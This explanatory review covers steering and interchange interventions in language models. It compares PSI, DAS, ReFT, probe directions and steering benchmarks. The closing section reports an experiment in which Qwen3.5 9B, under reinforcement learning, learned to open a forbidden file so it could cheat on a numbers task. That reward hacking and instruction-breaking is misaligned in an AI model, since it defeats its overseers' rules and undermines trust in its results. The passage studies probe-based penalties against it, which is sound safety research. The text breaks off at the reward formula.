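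The experimenter needs a source prompt for each value of the variable, and can get only the outputs that the high-level model allows. The score must also come from prompt pairs for which the interchange should change the answer. Muratore and Mathis report an extreme case for GPT-2 on indirect object identification, the name-completion task described earlier. One variable in the benchmark's high-level model is the identity of the repeated name, and changing it alone never changes the correct answer. Leaving the model unchanged therefore scores 100.0%, while a random subspace scores 99.4% and a learned subspace 99.7%. These scores are not evidence that anyone could use the subspace to change the answer.

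### Control without a matching variable

The three-neuron network described earlier shows why the implication fails in the other direction. Its output is $h_1 + 2h_3$. The first neuron holds a variable $v$, which is 1 or −1, and the third neuron is 0 on every input. Suppose an output above 0 counts as "yes".

Swapping the third neuron's value between two prompts replaces 0 with 0, so it has no effect. But adding 1 to that neuron gives −1 + 2 = 1 when $v$ is −1 and 1 + 2 = 3 when $v$ is 1, so the network answers "yes" to every prompt. Geiger and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to activations like this one, which have the same value for every possible input. Steering can act on such an activation, but no interchange intervention on it can change the output.

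An interchange intervention succeeds only if the network writes the variable's value to the subspace while processing the source prompt, and later layers read the value from there. In steering, the experimenter supplies the value, so the intervention succeeds whenever later layers respond in the desired way, even if the network itself never writes anything to that subspace.

Steering can still be a case of causal abstraction if one changes which interventions the theory translates. The definition given earlier used $\tau$ to translate both states and interventions. Geiger and colleagues use a separate function, $\omega$, for interventions, so the condition becomes

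$$\tau(N_i(x)) = H_{\omega(i)}(\tau(x))$$

for every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ covers. In an interchange analysis, $\omega$ covers interchange interventions. To describe steering, one defines $\omega$ on steering interventions instead.

In the three-neuron network, the high-level model could have a switch $Z$ that is normally off. The high-level model outputs "yes" if $Z$ is on or $v$ is 1, and "no" otherwise. If $\omega$ maps "add 1 to the third neuron" to "turn $Z$ on", the condition holds for every input, and the high-level model is an exact abstraction of the network. Geiger and colleagues treat ablation, which removes or overwrites part of an activation, in much the same way, with a variable that records whether the ablation has taken place.

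The abstraction is correct but not very informative. The network never turns $Z$ on by itself, so the high-level model shows what an experimenter can do to the network but little about how it normally reaches an answer. Geiger and colleagues conclude that an analysis whose $\omega$ leaves out interchange interventions will not uncover how a network reasons, though it may reveal how to control that reasoning.

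Interchange interventions can also produce activations that no real input does, so the contrast is smaller than it sounds. Suppose a network's activations fill a disc of radius 1, with the source at (1, 0) and the base at (0, 1). Copying the first coordinate from source to base gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from the centre. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* proves that, for most shapes, such copying will produce a point outside the shape if one tries enough pairs. In its experiments, activations moved away from their natural distribution under three common methods, including the form of distributed alignment search (DAS) used on Alpaca.

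Such a shift is harmless if it lies in directions that later layers ignore. It can mislead if it activates a pathway that real inputs never use, or changes some behaviour that the test doesn't measure. In the Alpaca experiment, an extra training penalty reduced the shift without reducing accuracy. An interchange intervention puts a natural value into the subspace, but the combination of that value with the rest of the activation may be unnatural. With steering, the value itself may be unnatural too, so the two methods differ partly in degree.

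### Replacing the algorithm with a list of answers

Muratore and Mathis's Programmable Semantic Interventions (PSI) trains one subspace for both interchange and steering. It builds on the observation that IIA uses only the high-level model's final output, so a researcher who can state the expected output directly doesn't have to write the whole algorithm.

PSI requires the researcher to supply a list of possible answers, one for each value of the variable, and a transport rule. The rule specifies how the model's preferences among those answers should change after a swap.

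In Muratore and Mathis's example, the base prompt states that coconuts are brown, then asks what colour they are. The four options are labelled X, C, P and A, and brown is the second option. The variable is the position of the correct option, so the list of answers is (X, C, P, A), in the order the prompt presents them. The researcher can write this list without knowing the right answer.

The method then measures the probability $p_i$ that the unmodified model gives to each answer on the list, and rescales these probabilities so that they add up to 1:

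$$Z = \sum_i p_i, \qquad q_i = \frac{p_i}{Z}$$

Here $Z$ is the total probability on the list, not the switch in the earlier example. If the model gives 0.70 to C and 0.05 to each of the others, $Z$ is 0.85 and $q$ is (0.06, 0.82, 0.06, 0.06). Muratore and Mathis call $q$ the model's reading.

Suppose a source prompt has labels K, B, Q and D, and its fourth option is correct. The simplest transport rule uses the source's reading as the target for the base. If the model is as confident about the source as it is about the base, the target is (0.06, 0.06, 0.06, 0.82). After the swap, the base should therefore answer A, its own fourth label, rather than D, which isn't among its options. For the benchmark's questions about cities, the rule changes the reading only if the prompt asks about the swapped attribute.

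Training searches for the subspace that brings the reading after the swap, $q_{\text{new}}$, as close as possible to the target $t$. The standard measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the two readings are the same:

$$L_{\text{swap}} = \sum_i t_i \log\frac{t_i}{q_{\text{new},i}}$$

For the coconut question, this loss is about 2.0 if the swap has no effect and 0 if it works perfectly. Gradient descent minimises its average over many random pairs, with the model's weights fixed. This form of the loss does not depend on the total probability remaining on the list. Muratore and Mathis also tried a form that rewards keeping probability on the list, and the choice of form matters for addition.

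On multiple choice, PSI saves effort with little loss of accuracy. At layer 17 of Gemma-2 2B, with the same amount of training, PSI's IIA was 90.2% and DAS's was 91.7%, a difference of about two test pairs. PSI did worse than DAS on the city questions. The list for these questions contains every continent, country and language in the data, and the model spreads its probability widely. When the variable was the continent, the top entry in its reading was correct only 44% of the time. The list for addition saves less work because it consists of the sum with and without the carry, and writing these requires solving the problem.

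### Requesting an answer without a source prompt

Since the researcher chose the list, each entry has a known meaning, and it is possible to ask for a particular reading directly. PSI does this with a controller that adds an edit inside the subspace. Let $R$ be the matrix whose columns span the subspace, as before, and let $\ell(q)$ be the log-odds of each answer against the last one on the list, $\log(q_i/q_k)$. The controller computes

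$$\zeta = G\,[\ell(t) - \ell(q)], \qquad h_{\text{new}} = h + R\zeta$$

where $t$ is now the requested reading, $q$ is the model's current reading and $G$ is a learned matrix.

Suppose someone wants the model to choose the first option in the coconut question, with the same confidence it had in the second. The current log-odds are (0, 2.6, 0) and the requested ones are (2.6, 0, 0), so the difference is (2.6, −2.6, 0). $G$ converts these three numbers into an edit in the 16-dimensional subspace, so the controller has only 48 learned numbers. If the current log-odds already match the requested ones, the edit is zero, whereas a fixed steering vector would still change the activation.

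The subspace and the controller learn together, by minimising

$$L = L_{\text{swap}} + \lambda L_{\text{request}}$$

The request loss measures the same distance as the swap loss, but after the controller's edit instead of a swap. During training, half the requests are the model's readings on other prompts, and half are random. With $\lambda = 0$, the method only locates the variable. The control experiments use $\lambda = 1$.

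A cap limits how far the controller can move an activation. For the multiple-choice task, the cap is the 95th percentile of the distance between the activations of two random training prompts. This cap is fairly loose because that distance covers all 2,304 dimensions of the activation, while the whole edit can fall within 16 dimensions. The cap rules out the very large edits that people sometimes use in steering, but not every unnatural activation.

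### Results on multiple choice and addition

Muratore and Mathis tested requests for one definite answer on held-out prompts and let the model generate freely. On multiple choice, the model gave the requested answer 94.8% of the time. They also attached the same kind of controller to other subspaces of the same size, which they had fixed beforehand. The appendix gives IIA for some of these subspaces at the same layer:

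| Subspace at layer 17 of Gemma-2 2B | IIA | Requests realised |
|---|---|---|
| PSI, trained together with the controller | about 88–89% | 94.8% |
| DAS | 91.7% | 81.7% |
| Principal components | not reported | 83.9% |
| Random | 33.3% | 34.2% |

The figure for jointly trained PSI is an estimate, based on the finding that adding the request loss lowers IIA by 1.9 points. The DAS score comes from a comparison with matched training budgets and may not be for the exact subspace that received the controller. Principal components are the directions along which the activations vary most, and finding them doesn't require a high-level model. The nearest available score is 81%, for a method that chooses among principal components, at its best layer.

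The model can also follow requests for mixed readings, such as an even split between two options. Muratore and Mathis measured the share of probability on the wrong answers in the list, which was 0.44 with no edit, 0.18 after an interchange with the training prompt whose reading was closest to the request, and 0.10 with the controller.

Addition was much harder. For 47 + 28, the list contains 75, the sum with the carry, and 65, the sum without it. With the controller, the model gave the requested sum 63.7% of the time, compared with 50.8% for interchange from a real source prompt. Chance is 50%, because about half of requests are for the answer the model would have given anyway. If the controller never disturbs those answers, it changes about 27% of the answers it should change.

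That figure depends heavily on what counts as success. After the edit, the model gives the requested sum a higher probability than the other listed sum 93.2% of the time. But only 0.29 of its probability is then on the list, so it often writes some other number. Training that rewards keeping probability on the list raises that share to 0.66. It also raises success in free generation to 75.0%, but lowers success on the choice between the two sums to 77.3%. For someone who needs correct sums, free generation is the relevant test, and the 93.2% would greatly overstate how useful the method is.

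### IIA as a guide to control

On multiple choice, IIA is a correct guide to the random subspace, which is useless for steering, but it is much less informative about the other three. DAS has the highest known IIA of the three but the lowest control. Principal components give slightly more control, even though they were not fitted to the task. DAS's 91.7% also overstates how well it separates position from letter, because the average includes easier pairs. On the hardest pairs, where both the position and the labels differ, DAS scored 85.6% and PSI without the request loss scored 79.3%.

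Adding the request loss lowers IIA by 1.9 points and raises control by 7.9. Training longer on interchange alone doesn't have the same effect. Muratore and Mathis trained subspaces this way for 8, 32 and 64 passes through the data and then attached a controller. Control stayed at about 90%, against 97.5% with joint training, measured by which listed answer the model preferred. Many subspaces seem to carry the position well enough for interchange, and some seem easier to write to than others.

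The 94.8% is weak evidence that IIA leads to control, because training rewarded control directly. DAS is a fairer test, since it was optimised only for interchange before the controller was attached. Its 81.7% is far above the 34.2% for the random subspace. The two controllers have the same form and size, so the difference must come from the subspaces. A high IIA therefore seems to indicate that some control is possible, but four subspaces at one layer of one model are far too few to estimate how strongly IIA and control are correlated.

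PSI's highest IIA for the carry in Gemma-2 was 46%, compared with 26% for a random subspace, which is weak evidence that the model has a carry variable. Yet the controller could usually make the model prefer whichever sum the experimenter chose. An edit that raises or lowers the tens digit by one would have this effect whether or not the model has a carry variable.

IIA can also be a poor guide to what the model is doing. Muratore and Mathis trained subspaces on science questions, using either the model's own readings or the correct answers as targets. They then copied each subspace from one question to another and checked whether the model gave the same option it had chosen for the source question. When the model had been wrong about the source, it repeated that option 85.9% of the time with the subspace trained on its own readings and 72.1% with the one trained on correct answers. The benchmark's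 IIA was slightly higher for the subspace trained on correct answers, at 71.5% versus 70.0%, because it uses only pairs that the model gets right and compares the output with the correct answer. The subspace with the lower IIA would probably be better for transferring or studying the model's mistakes.

### Other steering methods based on interchange

Researchers can also use interchange interventions to train a steering direction without a list of answers. Yuntai Bao, Xuhong Zhang and colleagues do this in *Faithful Bi-directional Model Steering via Distribution Matching and Distributed Interchange Interventions*, published at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2026. As Muratore and Mathis describe the method, the researcher supplies contrasting sets of prompts, some of which evoke a concept. Training adjusts the intervention until the model's output distribution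 matches its distribution on the prompts that evoke the concept.

At run time, the method sets the activation's component along a single direction to a fixed value. If $v$ is the direction, of length 1, and $c$ is the value, then

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + (c - v^\top h)\,v$$

This method moves each activation by whatever amount it takes to reach $c$, whereas adding a fixed vector would move them all by the same amount. The target is the model's own behaviour, and the researcher doesn't have to write an algorithm. Success would show that the direction can reproduce the effect of a prompt that evokes the concept, but it wouldn't test any claim about the steps by which the model uses that concept.

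The idea of turning interchange into a tool for control is older. Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and others, including some of the researchers who developed DAS, introduced representation finetuning in *ReFT* (2024). One can rearrange the earlier formula for an interchange intervention as

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{base}} + R\,(R^\top h_{\text{source}} - R^\top h_{\text{base}})$$

The main version of representation finetuning, called LoReFT, replaces the source's component with a learned function of the current activation:

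$$h_{\text{new}} = h + R\,(Wh + a - R^\top h)$$

Gradient descent fits $R$, $W$ and $a$ to examples of a task, while the model's weights stay fixed. The method uses no source prompt or high-level model. PSI's controller also computes an edit inside a subspace and adds it to the activation, but it takes the requested reading as an input, so one training run covers every request.

On eight sets of commonsense questions, LoReFT brought LLaMA-7B to an average of 80.2% while training about 0.03% as many parameters as the model contains. LoRA, a popular method that learns small changes to the weights, reached 74.7% while training 0.83%. In a test of instruction following, judges preferred the answers of Llama-2 7B with LoReFT to those of an older OpenAI model 85.6% of the time, compared with 80.9% after finetuning all the weights. But on arithmetic problems that require written reasoning, LoReFT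 brought LLaMA-7B to only 42.6%, while LoRA brought it to 46.9%. *ReFT* suggests that LoReFT did worse on these problems because the intervention's effect fades over long answers and because the problems are harder.

This is a practical benefit of research on causal abstraction, though it doesn't confirm any particular high-level model. *ReFT* notes that the method's power may come from creating new causal pathways or changing the strength of existing ones. If so, LoReFT can teach a model to follow instructions through a subspace that played no part in following them before training.

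Later work has improved how steering interventions are trained without returning to high-level models. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) found that training with a preference-based objective steered Gemma models towards chosen concepts more effectively than the usual training to predict text. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) describes two common failures, in which the response either leaves out the concept or includes it but ignores the user's instruction. An IIA score measured on one-letter answers could give some indication of weak control, but hardly any of whether the model will ignore instructions.

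### What steering can establish about the high-level model

Successful steering shows that an edit produces a particular change under the tested conditions. That result is weaker evidence for a high-level model if something else could have produced the same change.

The success of PSI's controller on multiple-choice questions is fairly good evidence that later layers combine its edit with the labels in the prompt, as the high-level model predicts. The controller receives readings in order of position and has no access to the letters. Two prompts with the same reading and the same request therefore get the same edit, even if one has the labels X, C, P and A and the other K, B, Q and D. If the request is for the first option, that edit should make the model answer X to one prompt and K to the other. An edit that simply made a particular letter more likely could not produce both answers.

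The controller's success doesn't test the first half of the high-level model, in which the network finds the correct position by matching the colour in the statement to the options. The controller overwrites the result of that step, so it would work equally well if the network had found the position another way, or had not written it to the subspace at all. An interchange from a source with different labels is a better test, because the network itself has to write the position to the subspace. Even then, a subspace can change the output through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use.

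The high-level model does not cover the mixed readings. In the algorithm, the position is first, second, third or fourth, and no value means "half first and half second", but the controller can produce a nearly even split. Formally, $\omega$ does not translate this edit. The experimenter has more control over the network than the algorithm describes, so these successes cannot count as confirmation of its predictions.

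Joshi and colleagues describe the general problem using equivalence classes, which are sets of hypotheses that the available experiments cannot distinguish. In their analogy, two iron filings, one of them magnetised, look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. The hypotheses "the edit changes the carry" and "the edit changes the tens digit" belong to the same class as long as the test only checks for the sum with or without the carry. Repeating that test on thousands of new sums would give a more precise success rate but would not separate the two hypotheses.

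Muratore and Mathis also tested the position variable by changing the labels from letters to the digits 1 to 4, keeping their trained subspaces fixed. When the source had digits and the base had letters, the swap produced the predicted letter on 92–96% of pairs. When the base had digits, it produced the predicted digit on only 45–49%, although the model answers 95% of digit-labelled questions correctly. A swap with no effect would score 32%.

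The network evidently writes the position to the subspace for both kinds of question. With letters, later layers mostly use the subspace to choose the answer, but with digits they must also use information from elsewhere. The high-level model may still be right about digit-labelled questions, with the position stored in several places, or the network may use a different method for them. Steering through this subspace will probably give much less control when the options are numbered, which can't be inferred from the 94.8% for lettered options.

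## Whether detection scores predict steering success

Many people steer language models without measuring interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). They train a probe or pick a feature from a sparse autoencoder, check how well it detects a concept, and then add the corresponding direction to the model's activations. A common detection score is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen example with the concept scores higher than a randomly chosen one without it. The AUC is 0.5 for a useless detector and 1 for a perfect one. If better detection meant better steering, the direction with the highest AUC would also be the best one to steer with.

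### A perfect detector that fails to steer

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) compares two behaviours of Gemma 2 2B, one of which is output format. When asked for JSON, a plain-text data format, the model always wraps its answer in a code fence, a marker made of three backticks. Every token has a row of output weights, and pushing an activation along that row makes the token more likely. The researchers subtracted the fence's row from the opening brace's row.

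Projecting activations onto this direction separated fenced answers from unfenced ones. Adding the same direction at layers 20 to 25 removed the fence from every answer, and the answers were still valid and correct. None of 100 random directions of the same size had any effect.

The other behaviour was making things up. The researchers asked 50 questions about invented things, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 matching questions about real ones. Gemma answered roughly 70% of the questions about invented things as if they were real. Yet when the researchers scored each question with a probe trained on the others, the probes separated the two kinds of question with an AUC of 1.000 from layer 5 onwards. The probes might have been reacting to odd-looking names, but one attention head also separated obscure real entities from common ones with an AUC of 0.993, which is some evidence that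 the model tracks how familiar an entity is.

Steering with the detectors worked poorly. The difference between the average activations for invented and real entities also had an AUC of 1.000, but adding it made the model decline less often. One sparse autoencoder feature was active on 88% of the invented entities and none of the real ones, but amplifying it by a factor of up to fifty did not change how often the model declined.

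To make the model decline, the researchers again used the output weights, this time to build a refusal direction. They averaged the rows for words that open a refusal, such as "No" and "cannot", and subtracted the average for words that open an answer, such as "Yes". They built a detecting direction in the same way, from cautious openings such as "Unfortunately" minus confident ones such as "Paris". The detecting direction also separated invented from real entities almost perfectly. The refusal direction had a cosine of 0.12 with the detecting direction, an angle of about 83 degrees, and a cosine of −0.06 with the difference of averages.

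Unrelated directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in size. Galeone and colleagues therefore treat 0.12 as a weak but real relationship, especially as it lay between 0.12 and 0.20 in all four models they measured. There may be a simpler explanation, because the word lists overlap. Both directions add "I" and subtract "The", while "It" counts towards one and against the other. The detecting direction uses two lists of five words and the refusal direction two lists of four. If all the rows were equally long and otherwise unrelated, the cosine would be

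$$\frac{\frac{1}{5}\cdot\frac{1}{4}\,(1+1-1)}{\sqrt{10/25}\,\sqrt{8/16}} \approx 0.11$$

The overlap would raise the cosine in every model, so the agreement between models is weak evidence of anything else. The overlap doesn't affect the main result that the detecting and refusal directions are far from aligned.

### The 15-degree rotation

Galeone and colleagues next mixed the two directions. If $d$ is the detecting direction and $r$ is the part of the refusal direction at right angles to it, then

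$$d_\theta = \cos\theta\; d + \sin\theta\; r$$

At 15 degrees, this is 0.97 times the first plus 0.26 times the second. In a test on new questions, the share the model declined rose from 40% to 73% for 30 entities with obviously invented names, and from 13% to 60% for 30 subtler fabrications, such as who signed the Treaty of Valmora. The model wrongly declined one of 55 questions about real things.

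This is a clear improvement over no steering, but the rotation may not have caused it. In an earlier trial with 20 invented entities, the model declined 12 without steering, 17 with the unrotated detecting direction, 18 with the direction rotated by 15 degrees and 16 with it rotated by 90 degrees. The harder test compared the rotated direction only with no steering, so the unrotated one might have done just as well. That would not be very surprising, because this detecting direction consists of output weights and so makes cautious openings more likely.

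Galeone and colleagues tested whether the angle predicts which behaviours can be steered and concluded that it does not. A format detector built from average activations is also nearly at right angles to the direction that removes the fence, although format is easy to steer. The angle for format had been zero only because the same vector was used for both detection and steering. There is also no single detecting direction to measure from, since the two near-perfect detectors of invented entities are almost perpendicular to each other. Llama 3.2 1B, with a cosine of 0.20, declines every question about an invented entity without any steering.

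The two behaviours did differ in how well the controlling direction worked as a detector, with an AUC of about 1 for format and about 0.7 for declining. With only two behaviours, this is a hypothesis for a larger study to test.

### Why the best detector can be the wrong direction

A network with two numbers shows how detection and control can come apart. Let $v$ be a concept that is either 1 or −1, let $n$ be unrelated variation, and suppose the activation is

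$$h_1 = v + n, \qquad h_2 = n$$

The perfect detector subtracts the second number from the first, so its direction is (1, −1). But when only the concept changes, the activation moves along (1, 0). Suppose later layers compute $h_1 + h_2$. Adding 2 to the first number then has exactly the same effect as changing $v$ from −1 to 1, while adding any multiple of (1, −1) has no effect because the two changes cancel. The direction (1, 0) therefore works for steering, but it is the worse detector because $h_1$ includes the unrelated variation.

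Probes tend towards directions like (1, −1) because training rewards them for cancelling whatever makes detection harder. If the activations with and without the concept have averages $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$, and both groups are normally distributed with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the best linear detector is

$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$$

The difference of averages leaves out $\Sigma^{-1}$. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, draw the same distinction and prefer the difference of averages for changing a model.

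That preference doesn't explain the Norlandia result, where the difference of averages made things worse. The direction there came from contrasting two kinds of question, so it probably represents something like "this entity is invented". Gemma already had that information and answered anyway, so strengthening it need not make the model decline. Contrasting runs in which the model declines with runs in which it answers would be a more natural way to get a steering vector.

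### Features chosen by AI agents

In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) asked ten AI agents to search a sparse autoencoder for features matching 20 concepts, such as Portuguese text or job postings. For each concept, an agent had to pick one of 131,072 features of Gemma 2 9B. The benchmark then scored the choice on separation and steering.

The separation score is 100 × (2 × AUC − 1), so chance is 0 and perfect separation is 100. For steering, a language model rates how strongly each answer expresses the concept, from 0 to 4. The steering score is the rise in this rating over that of the unsteered model or a random direction, whichever is higher, as a percentage of 4 points.

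The best agent on separation scored 92.91, close to the 98.92 for features that experts selected. The best agent on steering scored 31.47, compared with 57.75 for the experts' features. Tan and colleagues conclude that finding a selective feature does not readily lead to finding one that steers well.

The experts' features suggest that good separation doesn't guarantee strong steering, since they separated almost perfectly but produced an average rise of only 2.3 points out of 4. The gap between the separation score of 92.91 and the steering score of 31.47 is weaker evidence because the scales differ. A steering score of 100 would require every answer to go from no trace of the concept to the highest rating. Across the ten agents, average separation and steering scores have a correlation of about 0.88. Part of this may be because better agents choose features that are better in every respect,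 but the correlation gives little reason to think separation is irrelevant.

In the benchmark's most closely examined example, Portuguese, the separation and steering scores mostly agree. Claude Opus 5 chose a feature that scored 41.7 on separation and 0 on steering. GPT-5.6 Sol chose one that scored 100 on separation and 88.8 on steering. It steered slightly better than the experts' feature, even though it was only weakly active on Portuguese text and many other features were more active there.

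A real-estate example fits the paper's conclusion better. GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 rejected a feature that was sometimes active on advertisements unrelated to housing. Kimi K3 accepted it and got stronger steering, but 52.5% of the answers were degenerate, compared with 32.5% for the other two. The steering score does not penalize such answers.

### Predicting success in advance

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) also found a correlation between detection and steering, in a much broader comparison. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* covers 38 sets of multiple-choice questions about personality, truthfulness and safety, and six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. For each set and layer, they computed the difference $\mu$ between the average activations for desired and undesired answers. They then added multiples of $\mu$ to the activations and measured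 how quickly the model's preference for the desired answer rose, a slope they call steerability.

Their best predictor is a signal-to-noise ratio:

$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\lVert \mu \rVert^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_+) + \mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_-)}$$

The ratio is the squared distance between the two groups' averages divided by the total variance within the groups. Its correlation with steerability was between 0.69 and 0.82 depending on the model, and 0.74 across all models after controlling for either layer or dataset.

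The length of $\mu$ could produce some of this correlation. A longer vector raises the signal-to-noise ratio, and unless the experimenter rescales it, the same multiple of it also steers the model more strongly. But length can't explain all of the correlation, because a second measure, the average cosine between $\mu$ and the differences for individual pairs, doesn't depend on the length of $\mu$ and had correlations almost as high, at 0.63 to 0.82. In artificial data where Bhattarai and Alhanai knew the concept's true direction, the signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely $\mu$ matched that direction. They suggest this is why the ratio predicts steering.

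These results are compatible with those of Galeone and colleagues. The AUC of the probe for invented entities reached its maximum of 1.000 at layer 5, so it could not distinguish a good layer for steering from a bad one. The signal-to-noise ratio has no maximum. Bhattarai and Alhanai also scored the same vector they steered with, and derived it from contrasting answers rather than contrasting questions. But they measured preferences between listed options, and a vector that raises the probability of option B may still produce poor prose when the model writes freely.

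Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, steered the free writing of three small models towards 150 concepts on 50 prompts at many strengths, producing 1.4 million answers. A language model labelled each answer as understeered (the concept is missing), successful, or oversteered (the answer no longer makes sense). Averaged over all strengths, steering succeeded in only 11–23% of cases. The range of strengths that worked varied a lot between concepts.

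Formatting was the hardest kind of concept to steer here, with success rates of 7–15%, although Galeone and colleagues found it easy. The results may differ because a code fence depends on one choice at the start of an answer, while writing in capitals requires the same choice at every word.

Fan and colleagues predict the outcome of steering from its early effects instead of a detector's score. They start steering, let the model write a few tokens, and compare its activations with those of the unsteered model on the same text. A classifier then predicts which of three outcomes will follow. Its macro-F1, an average over the three outcomes that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was about 0.8 for difference-of-averages steering on familiar concepts, about 0.72 for the same method on new concepts, and 0.65 to 0.69 for probe directions on new concepts. The most informative signals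 were how closely the steering vector aligned with the steered activations and with the change steering had caused in them.

The classifier is useful for choosing a steering strength. Trying the 20 most promising strengths for each prompt found about 98% of the successes that an exhaustive search would find, while generating about 11% as many tokens. The classifier is less useful for predicting success in advance, because it can only be applied after someone has chosen a vector and begun steering.

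Probes and differences of averages also did about equally well in these experiments. Differences of averages succeeded more often on Qwen (19% against 11%), and probes slightly more often on Gemma and Llama. The strengths tested differed between the methods, so the comparison is rough. But it suggests that the problem with probe directions is a risk that varies from case to case.

### The price of control

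A steering vector can make a model mention yoga in every answer and ruin the answers. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, propose two measures that capture this. The intervention success rate is the share of outputs that show the intended feature. For $N$ prompts and strength $\alpha$,

$$\mathrm{ISR}(\alpha) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{\text{output } i \text{ shows the feature at strength } \alpha\}$$

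The coherence–intervention tradeoff is the curve of success rate against coherence as the intervention gets stronger. A language model rates coherence, which covers grammar, consistency and relevance to the prompt. Methods should be compared at the same coherence, because almost any method can raise its success rate by strengthening the intervention.

Bhalla and colleagues chose ten simple topics, including yoga, coffee and San Francisco, and 210 open-ended prompts that could fit any of them. Their probes detected every topic with 100% accuracy on test data in all four models, but steering with the probes took larger edits than steering with the logit lens to achieve similar success. The logit lens applies the model's final output step to an earlier activation, as in Billa's score. Bhalla and colleagues reversed it to work out which edit would make a given word more likely.

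When the output stayed close to normal coherence, the logit lens succeeded about half the time and a trained version of it about 60% of the time. Asking the model to talk about the topic worked better than any internal method. The test somewhat favours the lens, since success meant that the target word appeared in the output, and the lens promotes that word. On the harder task of answering English prompts in French, the researchers could not apply the logit lens, and prompting worked far better than the other methods.

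*AxBench* (2025), a benchmark by Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and others, measures detection and steering for the same concepts. A steered answer has to express the concept, follow the user's instruction and remain fluent. Prompting was the best steering method, followed by fine-tuning. The difference of averages was among the best methods for detection but steered much less well, and sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either.

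In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) measured how much steering reduces the number of correct answers. They tested Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire that automatically selects and adjusts sparse autoencoder features to match a description of a behaviour. They used 14 behaviours, such as being funny or concise, and 171 multiple-choice questions from 57 academic subjects. A language model rated behaviour and coherence out of 5.

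| | Behaviour | Coherence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, no change | 2.78 | 4.6 | 64.1% |
| Llama 8B, prompt | 2.98 | 4.6 | 66.2% |
| Llama 8B, Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.2 | 46.3% |
| Llama 8B, both | 3.86 | 2.5 | 52.9% |
| Llama 70B, no change | 3.09 | 4.9 | 85.5% |
| Llama 70B, prompt | 3.11 | 4.9 | 86.9% |
| Llama 70B, Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.9 | 73.4% |
| Llama 70B, both | 3.33 | 4.4 | 79.0% |

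Auto Steer reduced the smaller model's accuracy by almost 18 percentage points, which would be unacceptable for most purposes. The loss depended on the behaviour. The 8B model was 60.8% accurate when steered to be concise and 24.7% accurate when steered to be "educational".

Sprejer and colleagues conclude that prompting has the best balance, but the prompt raised the behaviour score by only 0.20 on the smaller model and 0.02 on the larger one. A method that changes almost nothing will naturally preserve accuracy. Auto Steer changed behaviour much more. A curve like Bhalla's would show whether a weaker version of Auto Steer could match the prompt's small effect with a similar loss of accuracy, but these experiments give only one point for each method.

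The broadest comparison is Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RealControlBench*. It includes several steering methods and tasks that resemble practical use. For instruction following, the prompting baseline asked the model outright to write in lowercase or to finish with "Hope this helps!". The steering methods had to produce the same behaviour from an activation direction, with no instruction in the prompt. This table gives the percentage of successes for prompting and for whichever steering method did best:

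| Task | Qwen3 8B: prompt | Steering | Llama 3.1 8B: prompt | Steering | Gemma 2 9B: prompt | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following an instruction | 95.6 | 39.3 | 90.9 | 28.0 | 89.9 | 34.0 |
| Using tools over several turns | 9.5 | 10.5 | 4.7 | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Judging whether an action is safe | 46.9 | 48.3 | 51.1 | 46.1 | 48.9 | 51.1 |
| Competition mathematics | 79.3 | 84.3 | 52.1 | 51.8 | 47.9 | 51.1 |

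Prompting works much better than steering for instruction following. No steering method produced the fixed closing sentence. Adding a single direction could plausibly make lowercase letters more likely throughout an answer, but it is much harder to see how the same constant addition could produce three particular words at the end.

Steering's leads elsewhere are small and less impressive than they look. Each steering figure is the best of five or six methods, and Cai and colleagues found that no method was consistently best. Out of 600 tool-use conversations, steering leads by six on Qwen and by one on Gemma. The mathematics result on Qwen is more encouraging, since steering also beat the unsteered model's 81.4%. But no steering method improved Qwen's results on a second mathematics test.

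### When a prompt cannot do the job

Benchmarks usually test behaviours that someone can describe in a sentence, because a judge has to recognise success. That gives prompting an advantage, since whoever describes the behaviour has more or less written the prompt. A defender of steering could reply that prompting is the wrong comparison in cases where no prompt can do the job.

Steering could plausibly work in some cases where instructions fail. Telling a model that it is not being tested may fail because a model that treats the situation as a test may also discount the message. Subtracting a vector associated with treating the situation as a test does not depend on the model accepting that message. Users can also get a model to drop an instruction, and training can make it ignore one.

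The reply is a good reason to choose different tasks, but Marks's fair-fight rule still requires a comparison with other methods, such as filtering the training data or fine-tuning. If prompting fails at a task, that is no evidence that steering would succeed. The closest evidence comes from experiments that use internal directions during training instead of while the model runs.

### Probes as a training signal

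Earlier in 2026, Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* reported using probes to reward a model for hallucinating less. In November, Fel and colleagues, also at Goodfire, extended the idea to cheating, flattery and harmful answers. In their cheating experiment, Qwen3.5 9B had to combine given numbers to reach a target. It was given only an interval containing the target, and the prompt included an instruction not to open a file that held the exact number. The model could earn full reward without opening the file by learning that the target was always the lowest number in the interval.

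Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded only correct solutions, overrode the instruction within ten updates. The share of attempts that opened the file rose from about 15% to 100%, and honest solutions disappeared.

The researchers then used a direction at layer 19 that separates forbidden from permitted actions. For each attempt $i$, they took the highest projection onto this direction at any token, and standardised it within a group of 32 attempts to get a score $s_i$. The new reward was

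$$r_i' = r_i - \lambda s_i$$

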